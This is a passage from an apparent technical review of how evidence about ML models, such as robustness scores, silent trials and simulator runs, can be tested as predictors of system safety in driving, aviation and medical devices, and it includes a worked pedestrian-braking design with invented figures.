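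Without a stable distribution of requests there is no operational profile, so an engineer cannot calculate a pmi or treat a run of successful tests as a sample of future use. Developers therefore make other kinds of claims. One such claim is that the model lacks a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a certain kind of cyberattack. The evidence is mostly failed attempts to bring out the ability, which prove as little as failed adversarial attacks. A robustness test on a fixed set of prompts can reveal a problem, but its pass rate cannot be used to calculate the probability of failure in use.

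A safety argument can also claim that the new system is no more dangerous than the people or software it replaces. Lee and colleagues include a case study of a government system for evaluating tenders, where comparing the system with the existing process may be more practical than agreeing on the correct answer for every bid. But the existing process may never have undergone a safety assessment. If its error rate is unknown, the new system could be no worse and still pose an unacceptable risk.

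Lee and colleagues offer a catalogue of claims, arguments and evidence, and templates for four recurring situations: newly discovered abilities, comparisons without a correct answer, changing models, and decisions based on risk thresholds. They propose linking the safety case to live measurements so that it changes with the system. This would help a company that builds on another firm's language model, because it may not control when an update makes its test results obsolete.

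## How to design a case study that tests the link

Most case studies so far demonstrate only that a team can carry out a method, such as deriving a requirement or filling in a safety argument, and almost any result would have counted as a success. Dong and colleagues, for example, estimated how often an underwater vehicle's network misclassifies objects, but did not use the estimate to predict how often the vehicle would hit something. A case study tests the link only if its results could show that evidence about the model fails to predict how safe the system is.

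A case study can demonstrate a link between accuracy and safety without testing it. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, examined an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. They replaced the camera and its neural network, TaxiNet, with a table of how often the network gives each answer, then used the table to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. They also added a runtime guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. On the images that passed, the network estimated the heading correctly 76 percent of the time, up from 70, and the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway fell. They conclude that better accuracy "translates into improved safety". But they had calculated that probability from the accuracy table, so better accuracy could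 hardly have led to any other result.

### What a test needs

1. The team states the system claim before testing: a harmful event, the operating conditions and a maximum rate. Otherwise it could later pick whichever event the model's score happens to predict.
2. It uses several models whose robustness scores clearly differ. With two models, a worthless score still picks the safer one half the time. With four, it gets the whole order right only once in 24 tries.
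3. It changes nothing else in the system, so that differences in safety come from the model.
4. It writes down the failure rate it expects with each model, using only tests of the model and the known design of the rest of the system.
5. It measures the failure rate in closed loop, in encounters that played no part in the prediction.
6. It states in advance which results would mean that the prediction has failed.

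Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, came close to this design. They trained eight kinds of lidar detector, saved each one halfway through training and again at the end, and tested each of the resulting 16 detectors in the same driving software. With each detector, the software drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km through dense traffic in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The detectors' average precision had an absolute correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions, which rose to 0.955 when nearby objects counted for more. A reliable score would save time, since calculating one takes about four minutes and the drives take three days.

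However, Schreier and colleagues calculated the scores from recordings of the same drives in which they counted the collisions, so the scores were not predictions made in advance. Including half-trained detectors may also have widened the range of detector quality, which tends to raise a correlation. With 16 detectors, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.74 and 0.97, around the measured 0.90. They also used only one planner.

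Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found much weaker links on the same set of routes. They tested 82 variants of a network that handles everything from sensor data to planned path. Two open-loop scores that had seemed to predict driving success in earlier research had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with CARLA's overall driving score. Schreier and colleagues had found 0.81 for average precision. Aich and colleagues' own score, which gives more weight to errors made when the network is uncertain, reached 0.69, so it accounts for just under half of the variation. That result may be optimistic, because they optimised the score's weights and report no check on models excluded from that optimisation. One likely reason for the difference is that Schreier and colleagues replaced only the detector, leaving a tracker and a planner to absorb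 some of its errors.

### A worked design for pedestrian braking

The numbers in this example are invented. A car drives at 12 metres per second (43 km/h). In every run, a person steps out from behind a parked van 24 metres ahead and stops in the lane. Light, weather and clothing vary in proportions the team fixed beforehand. The claim is that the car touches the person in at most 1 percent of these encounters. This limit is far too lenient for a real car, but it is practical to test.

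Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 12 metres to stop. That leaves 12 metres to detect the person, and the camera takes ten images over that distance. The tracker confirms a person after four detections in a row, the same rule that Schreier and colleagues used. The team trains one network in four different ways and tests each version on disturbed images of pedestrians up to 60 metres away. Three quarters of the images show people more than 24 metres away.

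| Detector | Missed beyond 24 m | Missed within 24 m | Missed overall | Predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 40% | 4.1% |
| B | 40% | 8% | 32% | 2.5% |
| C | 35% | 5% | 27.5% | 0.9% |
| D | 21% | 7% | 17.5% | 1.9% |

Detector D has the best overall score because it is good at spotting distant people, but a system using it is predicted to hit about twice as many people as one using C. A team could probably produce such a detector by training mainly on small, distant figures. The study would be much less useful without D, because the overall score and the predicted collisions both improve from A to C, and an experiment with only those three would seem to confirm both as guides to safety. With D included, at least one of the two measures must be wrong, because they rank C and D in opposite orders.

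The team must choose the 24-metre limit before it sees any results. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) likewise recommends naming in advance the subsets of driving data that matter for safety, and spending a limited testing budget on those most likely to reveal dangerous misses.

The predictions in the table assume that misses are independent from one image to the next, an assumption that earlier sections gave good reason to doubt. If C also had a blind spot and never detected 1 percent of people, its collision rate would be 1.9 percent, the same as D's, while its miss rate within 24 metres would rise only from 5 to 6 percent. A better prediction would come from filming real approaches, running each detector on the film, and passing its actual sequence of hits and misses to the tracker.

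The team then repeats the experiment without the tracker, so that the car brakes whenever the detector finds a person in a single image. Each detector's score is unchanged, so a method that uses only the score must predict the same collision rate as before. A method that accounts for the design predicts almost no collisions, because a detector with scattered misses would rarely miss the person in all ten images. If the car still hits 1 percent of people, the misses must come in long runs.

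In the stop-sign experiments by Wang and colleagues, tracking protected the car because the sign was in view for a long time. Here the person appears late, and waiting for four detections uses up braking distance. But without tracking, if the detector reports a nonexistent person in one image out of 1,000, the car brakes needlessly up to 36 times an hour. The system claim therefore needs a second limit, on needless braking.

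### How many runs it takes

To tell a collision rate p₁ from a rate p₂, the team needs about this many runs with each detector:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real one at 80 percent. For rates of 1 and 2 percent, n is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300. Testing four detectors, each with and without tracking, takes about 18,400 runs, or about 150 hours on one computer at 30 seconds per run.

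Smaller rates need many more runs. Telling 0.1 percent from 0.2 percent takes about 23,500 runs per detector, and telling 1 in 100,000 from 2 in 100,000 takes about 2.35 million. The team can use somewhat fewer runs by giving every detector the same encounters, since differences between easy and hard encounters then largely cancel out. It should also name its main comparison, C against D, in advance. Four detectors make six pairs, and if all four were equally safe, testing every pair at the 5 percent level could produce a false difference in up to about a quarter of experiments.

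The team also needs a rule for deciding that the prediction has failed. In 2,300 runs, C should cause about 21 collisions. If the predicted rate is right, the count will fall between 12 and 30 about 95 percent of the time. For D, the expected count is 43 and the corresponding range is 31 to 56. The team could declare the prediction wrong if either count falls outside its range, or if D causes no more collisions than C. The ranges should be somewhat wider than these because the predictions rely on estimated miss rates. But if the ranges include every plausible count, the study can't test the prediction and becomes a demonstration again.

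### Importance sampling

Most runs teach the team little, because the car stops easily. *Importance sampling* draws difficult encounters more often than they occur in reality and then corrects for this:

estimated rate = (1/n) · Σ cᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over all n runs.

Here cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't, p(xᵢ) is how often encounter xᵢ occurs in reality, and q(xᵢ) is how often the test draws it.

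Suppose 2 percent of real encounters happen in rain at dusk, and the car hits the person in half of them. In all other conditions it hits one person in 2,500. The overall collision rate is about 1.04 percent, nearly all of it from rain at dusk, but 2,300 ordinary runs would include only about 46 such encounters. If the team draws half its runs from rain at dusk, each collision there counts as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each collision in other conditions counts as 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The estimate is still correct on average, and about 240 runs give the same precision as 2,300 ordinary ones.

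*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) uses this technique to estimate a self-driving car's crash rate in simulated natural traffic, and describes the estimate as unbiased. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses two related search methods to find rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system for which ordinary random testing had found none. It then groups the failures and traces them to particular flaws in the truck's perception, following the link between model and system from failure back to cause.

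The estimate is unbiased only if the test can draw every kind of encounter that might end in a crash. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) notes that the technique can fail when the test distribution covers the real one poorly. Suppose another 1 percent of encounters happen in low sun, and the car always hits the person in those. The true rate is then about 2 percent, but a team that never draws low sun still reports 1 percent. A team that draws it very rarely will usually see no such collision and report too low a rate, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. Occasionally it will see one, weight it very heavily and report far too high a rate.

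If the team compares detectors with a test designed around C's known failures, the test may seldom include the encounters in which D fails, making D look safer than it is. One remedy is to draw a tenth of the runs from the real distribution, so that no collision can have a weight above ten. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai used for his sample size, also holds for weighted estimates, and it checks how much of the set of failures the samples cover. Neither remedy corrects a wrong operational profile.

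### What five kinds of study can establish

The pedestrian experiment replaces the model and watches the system. Teams can also study the link in four other ways.

| Kind of study | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | Whether a better score goes with fewer system failures | Whether this holds with a different planner or vehicle |
| Injecting faults | How much harm a given error causes | How often the model makes that error |
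| Closed-loop proof | A limit on the failure probability of a mathematical model of the system | Whether the real system behaves like the mathematical model |
| Silent operation alongside a human | How often the model is wrong on live inputs | What happens when its output has consequences |
| Comparison with field records | Whether predicted and actual harm agree | Which part of the system caused a difference |

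Artificial pancreas research provides a good example of fault injection. An artificial pancreas measures the blood sugar of a person with type 1 diabetes and doses insulin automatically. Zhou and Ren (2022), in *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, connected two dosing algorithms to simulated patients and injected faults based on recalls and adverse events reported to the US Food and Drug Administration. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) injected 882 faults per patient scenario to compare safety monitors, varying which quantity was wrong, by how much, when and for how long.

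The method would work just as well for a learned component as for the conventional dosing algorithms. In the pedestrian experiment, the team could delete more and more detections in a row and record how many misses it takes before the car starts hitting people. They could then multiply the harm from each pattern of misses by how often the detector produces that pattern, and check the resulting prediction against the closed-loop runs.

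Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) give an example of closed-loop proof in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They returned to Boeing's taxiing system and divided its images into bright and dark. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91 percent of bright images and 54 percent of dark ones. The researchers then calculated the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 time steps, assuming at least a 90 percent chance that it starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead.

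| Lighting | Worst-case probability of straying |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the figure for darkness. The calculation covers every permitted starting position, which sampling could not do. But it models the aircraft as moving in coarse steps and assumes that the network's errors in successive images are independent.

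Păsăreanu and colleagues made a similar assumption about their guard. It rejects 18 percent of images, and the system aborts only after ten rejections in a row. If the rejections are independent, ten in a row occur about 3 times in 100 million, but if glare makes them cluster, the system could abort far more often.

In a *silent trial*, a model processes live cases, but the people handling them never see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. It scored 0.90 on held-back images from the original dataset, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. It scored 0.50 on live patients because it flagged nearly every kidney as obstructed.

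The researchers suspected differences in the patients' ages and in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for these barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before passing them to the model, the score rose to 0.85. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 on a second group of patients. A standard corruption test might well have missed the problem, because such tests add compression damage to clean images, and this model failed on images that had none.

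The final model caught 97 percent of obstructed kidneys, but those came from only 28 patients, so the true figure is uncertain. A smaller drop in performance seems to be common in silent trials. *DEPLOYR* describes a trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Most scored several percentage points lower on live data, partly because some data in the archive were missing at the moment of prediction. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports that a language-model system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatment also did somewhat worse in a three-month silent trial in 2025.

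A silent trial cannot show whether the model helps or harms patients, because nobody acts on the output. In actual use, a doctor might catch the model's errors or trust it too much. In silent trials in cars, the model also seldom faces the situations that its own driving would create, because a careful human driver does things like slowing down early near parked vans.

Field records are the only evidence here about actual harm. The Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a large US trial cited by Salako and Muhammad, kept records detailed enough to check a prediction. The vehicles in the trial warned their drivers of danger. The trial recorded vehicle data ten times a second along with video, and analysts could later sort the events into valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and cases where the system correctly gave no alert. For vehicles that brake by themselves, Salako and Muhammad cite a study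 of self-driving cars on public roads that simulated how the car would have continued without the intervention, and sometimes how other road users would have reacted.

Those records are a test only if someone predicted the rates beforehand. Crashes are also so rare that comparing two versions of a system takes a long time. To tell one collision per million kilometres from two, a team needs about 24 million kilometres with each version, and it may well have replaced both by then. Evidence about outcomes is also scarce in medicine. HealthDay (2026) reported that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only 3 of the 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States.

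### Whether the simulator can be trusted

Closed-loop simulator results apply to real cars only as far as the simulator resembles real roads. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without any evidence that these reflect real outcomes. It cites an analysis of the scoring rules for CARLA's public leaderboard, which count many failures that are not the tested car's fault and miss some accidents that could happen on a road. Schreier and colleagues and Aich and colleagues both used the leaderboard's driving score. Schreier and colleagues' separate count included every collision involving the car, whoever caused it.

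The measured comparisons of simulation and reality in earlier sections, such as the one by Shen and colleagues, cover only the model's outputs. Aich and colleagues also compared driving, using small vehicles. In the simulator, their uncertainty-weighted score predicted driving quality best. When a converted radio-controlled car drove a longer outdoor route, a plain average of the steering and speed-control errors predicted it better. The outdoor networks were smaller and simpler, which may explain part of the change, but a team that picked its score in the simulator would have had the wrong one for the outdoor route.

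Zhou and Ren went further with the artificial pancreas testbed, using it to reproduce real patients' blood sugar curves from a six-month clinical trial. This compares the whole system with real data, although reproducing known curves is easier than predicting new ones. The two simulated algorithms kept blood sugar in a safe range 93 and 79 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent in the trial. Better dosing could explain the difference, but so could simulated patients who are easier to treat than real ones.

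None of these studies compared collision rates in a simulator with those of a full-size car. For the pedestrian experiment, the team could repeat some encounters on a test track with a dummy. Counting collisions there would be nearly useless, because if 1 percent of encounters end in a collision, 100 track encounters have a 37 percent chance of producing none. The team should compare the simulator and the track on the steps that lead to a collision: how often the detector misses the dummy at each distance, how long each series of misses lasts, when braking begins and how quickly the car slows.

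Small differences in these steps can greatly change the result. If the real brakes take 0.2 seconds longer to act than the simulated ones, the car travels another 2.4 metres and has eight images instead of ten to confirm the person. The predicted collision rate then more than doubles, from 0.9 to 2.3 percent with detector C and from 1.9 to 4.2 percent with detector D. C is still the safer detector, but it no longer meets the 1 percent claim.

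Other simulator errors can change the order. If the developers trained D on fog from the same software the simulator uses, D has an advantage that it would lose in real fog. The team should use a different fog generator for the test, or include real fog in the track runs.

### Shared platforms, outside evaluators and failed predictions

Closed-loop tests are expensive to build, and their results are hard to compare if each laboratory chooses its own speeds and scoring. Shen and colleagues therefore built a prototype of a shared platform, PASS, for their stop-sign tests. It relies mainly on simulation but can also use real vehicles, and they planned to release all of it as open source so that other groups could add attacks and defences. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, also calls for competitions or benchmarks with a variety of safety problems.

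The National Academies say each dataset for such a benchmark should divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. The goal would be to train a model that keeps the risk below a tolerable level even if the mix of scenarios changes. Everyone would then be testing the same claim, fixed in advance. But a dataset alone supports only open-loop tests, so the organisers would also have to provide a simulator and a standard car to put the model in.

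Once a platform is public, developers can tune their models to it. The organisers can limit this by keeping some encounters secret and running the final tests themselves. Outside evaluators are also useful because a team that has spent a year on a prediction method has many small opportunities to bias the results in its favour, for instance by discarding a run as a simulator fault. In the silent trial by Kwong and colleagues, one group recorded the model's predictions, and the doctors who decided on surgery never saw them. In the pedestrian experiment, the people who run the car should likewise not know which detector is in it or what collision rate the other group has predicted.

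Without common rules, hospitals vary hugely in how they run silent trials and in what they measure, according to a review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

Teams should publish failed predictions too. Suppose 20 teams each use a worthless score to predict which of two detectors is safer. About ten will be right by chance, and if only those ten publish, the score will appear never to fail. Registering each prediction before the runs begin makes missing results visible, as trial registers do in medicine. Teams should also release the detectors' outputs and the record of every run, so that others can check whether a failed prediction came from clustered misses, a wrong operational profile or the simulator's brakes. Repeating a study can also change its result. Schreier and colleagues mention that a later team repeated Ul Haq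 and colleagues' steering experiments with improved methods and found a closer relationship between open-loop and closed-loop results.
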